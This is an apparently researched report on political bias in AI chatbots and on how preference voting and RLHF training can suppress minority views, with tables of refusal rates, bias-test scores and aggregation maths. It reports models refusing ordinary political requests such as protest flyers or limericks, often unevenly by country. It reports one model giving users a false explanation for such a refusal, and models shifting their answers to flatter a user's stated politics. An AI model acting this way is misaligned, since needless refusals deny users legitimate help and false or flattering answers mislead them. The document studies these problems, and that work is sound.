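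| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap did not extend to every kind of request. The models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, for both groups of countries. They also refused nearly all requests that involved violence against the authorities, regardless of country.

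Foreign law did not directly require any of these refusals, since the requests came from Australia and the models ran mostly on servers in the US. Some models cited such laws anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, responded that it couldn't criticise the king of Thailand or violate "lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. It may have learned to connect the Thai king with these laws from its training data, or Google may have trained it to avoid the subject.

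The refusals also don't follow the laws very closely. Turkey enforces laws against criticising its leaders, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive.

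The danger to protesters is a better reason for some of the refusals. Every flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country, so the obvious reading is that somebody plans to hand out the flyer there. In Thailand or Saudi Arabia, that person could be arrested. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. A warning would often be more useful than a refusal, though, because protesters can decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

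The Board worries that people in Brisbane who want to protest against China's government could get less help from AI models. This is plausible, but the flyer requests don't test it, because they are for a protest in China. The researchers could repeat the experiment with protests outside China's embassy in Australia.

Preference votes are an unlikely cause of the gap. Voters mostly dislike refusals, and there is no evidence that they feel differently when the request is about the king of Cambodia. Company policy probably matters more, given how much the models differ. Axios reports that xAI and Meta have both promoted their models as willing to answer questions that others refuse. xAI's Grok 4 Fast did comply with every request, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against President Xi.

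Models also gave users false explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Erdoğan, and once said its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or company policy has affected an answer, and to publish the requests they receive from governments.

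DeepSeek's opinions about China are a clearer sign of government influence. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on China's authorities were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable about China 84% of the time and about Turkey 2% of the time. DeepSeek is Chinese, so pressure from its government is an obvious explanation. But its models' refusal gaps were similar to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so a developer's home country doesn't explain the refusals.

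### How companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and a request for one defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades how similar the two answers are in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Separate measures count refusals and answers that mention opposing views.

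In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

The company also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two AI graders agreed on 92% of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The AI graders are consistent, but they could both miss the same faults. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but ignored the request. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal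 help.

OpenAI measures something slightly different. The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving the model's own political opinion
- covering only one side
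- refusing without a good reason

On OpenAI's test of political bias, which is scored from 0 to 1 with lower scores being better, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The liberal and conservative versions of a question differ in content as well as slant, and the grader doesn't compare the answers with each other. The test is good at finding a biased answer, but it could miss a difference in quality between two acceptable answers.

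OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers are about things like recipes or code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, up to 10% of the political answers could be biased without the total passing 0.01%.

Meta published the narrowest measure, saying that fewer than 1% of Llama 4's responses on debated topics showed unequal refusal rates, according to interest.co.nz. The measure doesn't count cases where a model answers both sides but helps one more, which may be why Llama 4 could do well on Meta's measure and poorly on Anthropic's. A low figure for debated topics also doesn't rule out the gap the Oversight Board found between countries.

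Meta now says its 2026 model Muse Spark is "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has sections on sycophancy, honesty and cultural values, but none on political bias, so it is hard to know what this claim is based on.

### Political pressure and users' own ratings

The White House's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" covers only models that federal agencies buy. It requires truth-seeking and neutrality, and mainly targets partisan judgements that developers build in on purpose. An accidental difference in how a model treats two similar requests doesn't obviously violate it.

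Even so, a company that sells to the government has a reason to show that its models are neutral. OpenAI published its tests three months after the order and Anthropic four months after, and Fortune connected Anthropic's announcement with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". But the order can't be the only reason, because Anthropic had been reporting political bias results since February 2025, and Meta advertised Llama 4's lower refusal rate that April.

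Users may still see bias in models that pass these tests. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the slant of answers to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants found the answers less slanted.

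This doesn't contradict the high scores on Anthropic's test, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one of them when answering an ordinary question. Many Democrats agreed, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as conservatives objecting to answers they dislike.

The ratings don't show what causes the lean. Meta blames internet training data, but Gizmodo notes that the company hasn't disclosed what it used to train Llama 4, so outsiders can't check.

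### Models that adapt to the person asking

Many studies measure a model's political lean by giving it a survey and comparing its answers with the public's. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that these studies partly measure sycophancy. They gave six models the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. They then repeated the questions with a short introduction in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

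Without an introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% for the conservative user and rose to between 85% and 93% for the progressive user.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the conservative introduction had a larger effect because models assume from the start that a left-leaning researcher is asking. When they asked models to describe the likely user, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most partisan questions, the models said 75% of the time that this user wanted the Democratic answer.

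The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that models adapt to users. A model that already leans left may predict that other people want the answer it would give. Starting at 75% also leaves less room to move left than right. Models that started further left shifted more for the conservative user, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as support. But there were only six models, and those that started further left had more room to move right.

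These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that angry liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than angry conservative ones. A progressive user moved the models only a little from their usual answers, but left them 35 to 43 points from an even split. A conservative user moved them much more, but left them only 7 to 36 points from an even split on the other side.

Either way, two people can get different answers to the same political question because of who they say they are. Preference votes may contribute, since Arena's voters favoured answers that agreed with them on contested moral questions. But models also learn to agree with users in earlier stages of training, and this experiment doesn't separate the causes.

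### Forced choices and open answers

Surveys also make the model pick a side. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, points out that a model taking a multiple-choice test can't answer that both sides have good arguments. The lean measured by such tests might therefore not appear in ordinary answers.

Tam gave the beginnings of 84 sentences to two versions of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, one from before Meta's post-training and one from after. The earlier version often took a side, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be a right. The later version gave a neutral description or arguments from both sides. A measure of partisanship inside the model varied less than a quarter as much between prompts after post-training as it had before.

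This suggests that pretraining supplied partisan opinions of both kinds and post-training taught the model to present them evenly. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference votes, because Meta's post-training also included example answers. Tam found that the internal pattern associated with partisanship remained after post-training, so a prompt that reveals the user's politics might bring partisan answers back.

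However, forced choices can't fully explain the lean. Participants in PARETO read open-ended answers, and liberals still approved of most models' answers more than conservatives did. An answer can list arguments for both sides but present one set more favourably, which Phan and colleagues' framing score is meant to detect.

A model that looks moderate on a forced-choice test can still treat people unequally. Phan and colleagues made models choose between pairs of US policies, then placed the models on a scale with American politicians, where Bernie Sanders scored −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Grok 4.3 was closest to the middle, at +3.0, but it had by far the lowest score on Anthropic's test of whether models help people equally.

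## Who the raters are and whose judgements are missing

A model trained on preference votes learns what the voters liked among the answers they saw, on the subjects they raised. Some people's judgements are therefore missing before anyone combines the votes. These people may never visit the voting site, or they may write in a language it rarely receives. Others vote but are not shown the answer they wanted.

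### Arena's anonymous voters

Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, compares the site to a democracy and calls voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But Arena's visitors vote anonymously, and the main fields in the votes it released in 2025 don't include the voter's age, country or occupation. Chiang and colleagues, who ran the site, expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers. That was a sensible guess, but they had not measured it.

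The experts in the same study, who agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time, were graduate students at Berkeley. Their agreement can't show whether pensioners or schoolteachers would have voted the same way.

People seem to take part unevenly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) follows 491,867 voters through a public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The log identifies voters only by a scrambled network address, so the count is approximate: an office may share one address, and one person may use several. The paper concentrates on votes between models that never changed, and the busiest 1% of addresses cast 22% of those votes.

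Among votes cast in the same month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to press "both are bad". Voters as a whole also became stricter between 2023 and 2024. For 14 pairs of unchanged models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People who first voted in 2024 were already stricter than those who had first voted in 2023, probably because they had used better AI elsewhere.

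However, when voters did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. Voters' experience therefore seems to affect whether they accept an answer more than which of two answers they prefer. This gives some reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show whether preferences differ by age or country.

Arena's mix of languages has broadened. In the data Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. LMArena reports that by mid-2025 slightly more than half were in English and the rest were in over 100 other languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. The overall gap is now fairly small, but many individual languages must still have very few votes, since a language with 0.1% of the 140,000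 votes Arena released in 2025 would have only 140.

### Paid raters

Companies that pay raters can find out who those raters are, but don't always publish this information or the instructions they give. Even the number of annotators behind HH-RLHF is uncertain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives 115, while Chiang and colleagues counted 143.

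The instructions raters receive can matter as much as their demographics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that OpenAI asked the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. Annotators who follow such instructions are partly judging on the company's behalf, so a more diverse group with the same instructions might still give similar ratings.

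Researchers have since built three large datasets that record who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers born in 75 countries and deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, the same annotators who showed little overall preference for agreeable answers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents the third dataset, HUMAINE, which covers the UK and the US.

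| Source | Raters | Comparisons | Balanced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena log, 2023–24 | 491,867 addresses | 1,795,852 | Nothing |
| HH-RLHF | 115 or 143 | 169,352 | Nothing |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | Age, gender and ethnicity, in its UK and US samples |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 people |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | About 24,000 | Age, ethnicity and politics |

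PRISM and HUMAINE paid £9 an hour. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90, depending on the annotator's country and education, and gave all annotators training and attention tests. All three recruited people who do paid tasks online, so they miss anyone who is rarely online or has no time for such work. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

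### How much groups disagree

PRISM's participants chose what to discuss with 21 models in late 2023. Some conversations could be about anything, and others were about the participants' values or a controversial issue. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. These differences were modest, and every subject attracted a varied group. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

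The models' rankings changed with the raters' region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied considerably. Rankings also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

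PRISM's ranking also differed from Arena's, with GPT models doing worse and several open models doing better. PRISM's more diverse participants may explain the difference, but the researchers also told every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, which would have removed much of the advantage that long answers have on Arena.

Kirk and colleagues let different samples of people pick a model for everybody, to see who loses when a narrow group chooses. When 100 American men chose, the result was generally worse for the US population than when a representative sample of 100 Americans did. When 100 white Americans chose, the result was better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model in the US sample had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four.

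HUMAINE has far more raters and newer models. Each participant chose a subject, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then judged them on five questions, including which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues ranked the 28 models overall and within each group, then compared the two rankings. A model's rank differed by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

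Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, had one of the largest age gaps. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people and ranked first with them in both countries.

These shifts are easy to exaggerate. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in taste could move one of them several places. The finding that age matters more than politics or ethnicity is more useful, because close scores affect all three comparisons. Petrova and her colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits people for studies like this one and benefits if developers think the choice of raters matters. But they have published their data, so others can check the findings.

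HUMAINE's participants also asked about different things than Arena's visitors did. Health was their most common subject, at 13% of conversations. Only 2.4% of their conversations were requests for technical help, while about 26% of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 involved coding. What people ask also limits what they can judge. When HUMAINE asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, perhaps because a chat about cooking or sport rarely tests a model's ethics.

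Matching a pool of raters to the census doesn't guarantee that it covers people's views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written about how an AI should behave. Only 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value was requested by more than a quarter. Among those who wanted truthfulness, some asked for sources, some for expert opinion, and others for unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether AI should seem human. The percentages are rough, because two people sorting the same responses agreed only moderately, but the variety is clear. Raters who vote between two answers can't use that vote to ask for something neither answer contains.

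### When every answer is alike

Suppose a grieving person asks a chatbot for comfort. Some raters would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes four secular answers, a religious rater can only choose the kindest or clearest of them. The vote records a preference for that answer but not the rater's wish for a religious one. Asking a thousand more religious raters would only measure more precisely which secular answer they prefer.

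Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as Community Alignment. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each: one from each end of a scale of values, a balanced one, and an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

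The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both scales, but the English answers of the 21 models tested nearly all fell at the secular, self-expressive end. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales.

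That 41% may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Many of those people were presumably happy with what models already write. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so the English answers may partly reflect what models learned from English text.

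Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. In four tries, the average model produced at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts. For the other 85%, a rater who wanted a traditional answer would have none to choose, and adding more raters wouldn't change that. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it mostly changed the wording rather than the values.

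To get more varied answers, the researchers had the model write all four together and instructed it to "represent diverse values". Each answer can then differ from the ones before it. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. The share of prompts with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%.

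They then tested whether the wider choice helps in training. An AI judge played a rater with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer, and labelled three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts. The first set came from repeated runs of Llama, the second from the 21 models in PRISM, and the third from Llama using the new method. Fine-tuning on either of the first two sets barely changed the model's behaviour, and the fine-tuned models matched the rater's preference better than the original model only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the third set did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

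This test isolates the effect of changing the answers because the imaginary rater stayed the same throughout. The same judge also scored the results, so the exact win rates might not hold with real people. Still, one model set up to vary its answers worked better than 21 that weren't, so adding more models is a poor substitute for this method.

Community Alignment uses the method for the first turn of each conversation, with three varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see where they disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. But the range of views still depends on the model, which may caricature a view or leave one out. Even with the new instruction, 40% of prompts had no traditional answer.

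### Acceptable answers in Malaysia

A rater may also like several answers but be able to vote for only one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this in Malaysia by letting people mark any number of answers as acceptable. They took topics from Malaysian online discussions, used AI models to write prompts about them, and had three models answer each prompt. Three people judged each set of answers.

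Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had more than one answer that at least two of the three people accepted. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted practical advice about office communication, and two also accepted an answer that discussed national identity. Training on a single winner would discard the second answer.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would hide. It isn't evidence that Malaysia's ethnic or regional groups want different answers, although some participants' written reasons did refer to local culture.

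The sample was also small. Of 53 people who registered, the researchers selected 44 to cover the main ethnic groups and a wide range of ages, but only 20 remained in the final data, and some age groups had just one person. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so a question about Sabah or Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, might not have reached anyone from there. They argue that recruiting more people would not be enough if developers still combined the judgements into a single winner.

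### Reweighting an unrepresentative pool

When a group is under-represented, an analyst can give each of its votes more weight:

weight of a vote = group's share of the population / group's share of the votes

Suppose two models, A and B, receive 1,000 votes. People aged 55 and over are 30% of the population but cast only 50 of the votes, or 5%. Younger people choose A 60% of the time, and older people choose it 30% of the time, so A wins 58.5% of the raw vote. If the votes are reweighted to match the population, each older person's vote counts six times and each younger person's about 0.74 times. A's share becomes 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, and its lead over B falls from 17 percentage points to 2.

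This correction works only if there are enough older voters. The next table keeps everything the same except their number.

| Older voters out of 1,000 | Weight of each older vote | Effect of one older voter switching | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.1 points | ±3 points |
| 50 | 6 | 0.6 points | ±4 points |
| 10 | 30 | 3 points | ±9 points |

With only two older voters, each of their votes would have a weight of 150, so A's share could only be 42%, 57% or 72%, depending on how those two voted. With no older voters to reweight, the analyst would have to use the younger voters' 60%, which assumes that older people agree with them.

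Petrova and colleagues use a more careful version for HUMAINE. Their statistical model gives each AI model an overall score, then estimates how much each age, ethnic and political group raises or lowers it. It averages these adjustments using census figures:

population score = overall score + (age + ethnicity + politics adjustments) / √3

The method also uses partial pooling, which pulls a group's adjustment towards zero unless its votes provide good evidence of a difference. This prevents two unusual voters from deciding the result. But a group with very few raters will appear to have average tastes even if it doesn't. The formula adds the three adjustments separately, so it can also miss a preference specific to, say, older Hispanic Republicans.

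HUMAINE avoids the worst of these problems by recruiting evenly, with at least 1,848 comparisons from each of its 22 groups. Arena can't reweight its public votes by age because it doesn't know its voters' ages. Even if it began asking, the reweighted results might be misleading, because a 70-year-old who tests new chatbots for fun may not vote like most people of that age.

Weighting votes also can't add missing prompts or answers. If older people would have asked more about pensions or arthritis, counting each of a few older voters' ratings of Python code six times won't supply those questions. Recruiting more older people would help, provided they can write their own prompts and choose between answers that really differ.

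## How combining votes shrinks minority views

Training turns a split vote into a far more lopsided set of answers. Even if a company recruited a perfect cross-section of the public, showed them varied answers and counted every vote correctly, the finished model might still almost never write the answer that a 20% minority of its raters wanted.

### From a 55% vote to 88% of answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A. The Bradley-Terry model fits their votes when

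e^(reward of A − reward of B) = p / (1 − p)

If 80% prefer A, the right-hand side is 4, because A gets four votes for every one for B. Putting this into RLHF's exact solution, with a KL penalty of β, gives the odds that the trained model writes A:

odds after training = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

DPO has the same solution. With β at 0.1, this solution raises the odds in the vote to the tenth power, so four to one becomes about a million to one. The table shows how often a fully trained model would write A if it wrote both answers equally often before training.

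| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a fully trained model would almost always give the answer that won 51% of the votes, even though a majority that small could easily be a sampling error. Starting with a model that favours B does little to prevent this. If A wins 80% of the votes and β is 0.1, the model would have to start out writing B a million times as often as A for the two to end up equally common.

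A minority does even worse if its members disagree with each other. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the votes between pairs of answers follow the same proportions, a model with β at 0.1 would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. If the other 45% all agreed on one answer, the model would choose the minimum wage 88% of the time.

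### What majority labels throw away

Developers who keep only the majority's choice on each pair make the imbalance worse before training begins, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote then look the same in the data.

Suppose five people judge each of many similar pairs of answers, and 55% of all raters prefer the first kind. The majority will then choose that kind in about 59% of pairs. With β at 0.1, a model trained on the majority labels would write it 98% of the time, while one trained on the individual votes would write it 88% of the time.

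Keeping only the majority's choice discards many votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) used three human-rated datasets in which the majority option got an average of 63%, 74% and 84% of the votes. Keeping the individual votes costs nothing extra, since the company has already paid for them.

### How much satisfaction the votes can lose

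Users may care more about how satisfied they are than about how often a model writes each answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much satisfaction training on votes can lose. They define distortion as a ratio:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction with the trained model

A distortion of 2 means that users are half as satisfied, on average, as they could have been. Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst case over every possible population of users.

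They assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people vote according to their own Bradley-Terry formula:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B)))

The number s describes how closely votes follow satisfaction. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At s = 4.6, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1% of the time. The analysis also assumes unlimited votes on a fixed list of answers to one prompt.

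The main results depend on one quantity:

D = (s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 4.6, D is about 2.34.

| Method | If the model may choose any answer | If the model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s, or without limit for some ways of pairing answers |

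No method can guarantee a distortion below D, because a single vote from each person doesn't show how strongly people feel. Take s = 4.6 and suppose that 10.5% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 89.5% get 0 from A and 0.05 from every other answer. A then wins almost exactly half its votes against each rival, and the rivals tie with one another. The votes don't show that A is better, even though its average satisfaction is 0.105, compared with 0.045 for the others.

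RLHF can do worse than this because it gives every answer a single score, which may come mostly from comparisons with an answer the model will rarely write. Suppose 96% of users rate three answers at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 4% rate them at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that nearly all the votes come from comparing the first or second answer with the third. The first wins 4.4% of its votes and the second 4.9%, so the second gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never writes the third answer and must stay close to its starting point, training will favour the second answer over the first, even though only 4% of users prefer it and its average rating is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the first.

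Such a case requires the answers in the votes to differ greatly from those the model writes. Many developers collect votes on their own model's answers, and Gölz and colleagues say they don't yet know how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the two sets of answers match. Their results also apply to Arena, which ranks models with the same formula. Its top-ranked model could in theory leave users several times less satisfied than a lower-ranked one. Votes alone can't rule this out, but there is no evidence that Arena's ranking is so far off.

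Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that would win at least half the votes, on average, against any other mixture. It does this without giving each answer a single score. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it spreads its answers over all three. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that when one answer beats every other, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives that answer. A 55% majority would then get its preferred answer every time, so Nash learning gives the minority no protection even though it has the best guarantee for average satisfaction.

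### When copies change the winner

A learned score can also change with the number of versions of an answer in the data. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B has the highest Borda score, at 0.70 to A's 0.60, because everyone prefers B to C.

If we now add four paraphrases of A, B loses most of the votes against each of them. Its score falls to 0.50, while A and its copies score 0.53 each, so A now wins although nobody has changed their mind. The same could happen when a model already tends to write one kind of answer, because its candidate answers will include many near-copies of that kind.

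The weighting that Procaccia and colleagues proposed would give A and its copies together roughly the weight of one answer. Exact copies don't change the result of Nash learning even without this weighting, but near-copies can.

### Comparing the repairs on one example

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep minority views in a model's answers. These methods are easiest to compare in a simple case where 80% of users always prefer answer A, 20% always prefer B, and each method works perfectly.

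| Method | Answers that are B | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, β = 0.1 | 0.0001% | 80% |
| Separate diversity control, set to match the votes | 20% | 68% |
| Several reward models, one picked at random | 20% | 68% |
| Maximising the worst-off group's reward | 50% | 50% |
| Personalisation | 20% | 100% |

Matching the votes lowers the share of satisfied users from 80% to 68%. Because the model has no information about which users belong to the minority, it gives most of its B answers to people who wanted A. This may be worthwhile if people return often or benefit from variety, but not if they ask one question and want one good answer.

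### Controlling diversity separately

The KL penalty does two jobs. It discourages answers that the starting model would rarely write, and it encourages the new model to vary its answers. Slocum and colleagues separate the two:

maximise: expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when it writes answers that the starting model considered unlikely. If α and β are equal, this is ordinary RLHF. In the two-answer case, the new solution is

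odds after training = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

With α at 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its votes, apart from the influence of its starting odds. Smaller increases in α do little for a minority. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 only reduces an 80% majority's share of the answers from 99.9999% to 99.9%.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. They compared the method with the usual way of getting variety, raising the sampling temperature so that the model picks unlikely words more often. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and their method gave a better trade-off than temperature in all nine combinations. At a temperature of 1.4, the ordinary DPO model produced strings of non-words.

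But diversity also made the model less likely to answer correctly on its first attempt. In a separate test on school maths problems, Slocum and colleagues set α 10% above β. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest problems, the more varied model solved 58% of them and the DPO model solved 49%. On the easiest problems, the more varied model's first attempt was right 24% of the time, compared with 34% for DPO. Most people ask a chatbot a question once, so they would notice the drop in first-attempt accuracy more than the gain over many attempts. The researchers found that their method worked best at a setting well below the one that matches the votes.

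### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues' 2025 method replaces the single reward model with a small group of weighted reward models. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have 60% of the total weight. The researchers call this pairwise calibration. The method requires several votes on each pair, but no data on who cast each vote or which groups people belong to.

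Training adds one reward model at a time. The first learns to predict the vote shares, and each later one is trained mainly to reduce the remaining errors. A developer can then train a separate language model on each reward model and, for each request, pick one of the language models at random, with probabilities set by the weights. Alternatively, the developer can show users answers from several of the models or let them choose a model.

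Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends only on how accurately they must match the votes, not on the number of raters. In tests on four datasets, one with AI-generated ratings, two to four reward models often matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models.

This comparison is a little unfair to single reward models, because an ordinary one can represent a 60–40 split with a small score gap. It is fairer as a comparison of finished language models, since hard optimisation against that small gap makes a model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time. However, the researchers didn't train any language models on their reward models. They had each reward model rank 100 answers to the same prompts and found that the rankings differed.

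The main drawback is the amount of computing required. Each reward model needs its own training run, and a developer that follows the plan fully must also train and store a language model for each reward model. Telling a single model to adopt different viewpoints would need much less computing, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that this often produces stereotypes.

### The worst-off group and the individual user

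A developer can also train for the group that does worst. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts raters into clusters with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each, and maximises the lowest reward any cluster receives. In the 80–20 example, this splits the answers evenly between A and B. Group size makes no difference, so a group of 1% would also get half the answers. This is a good rule if a bad answer could seriously harm the smaller group, but it's hard to justify when the disagreement is about tone.

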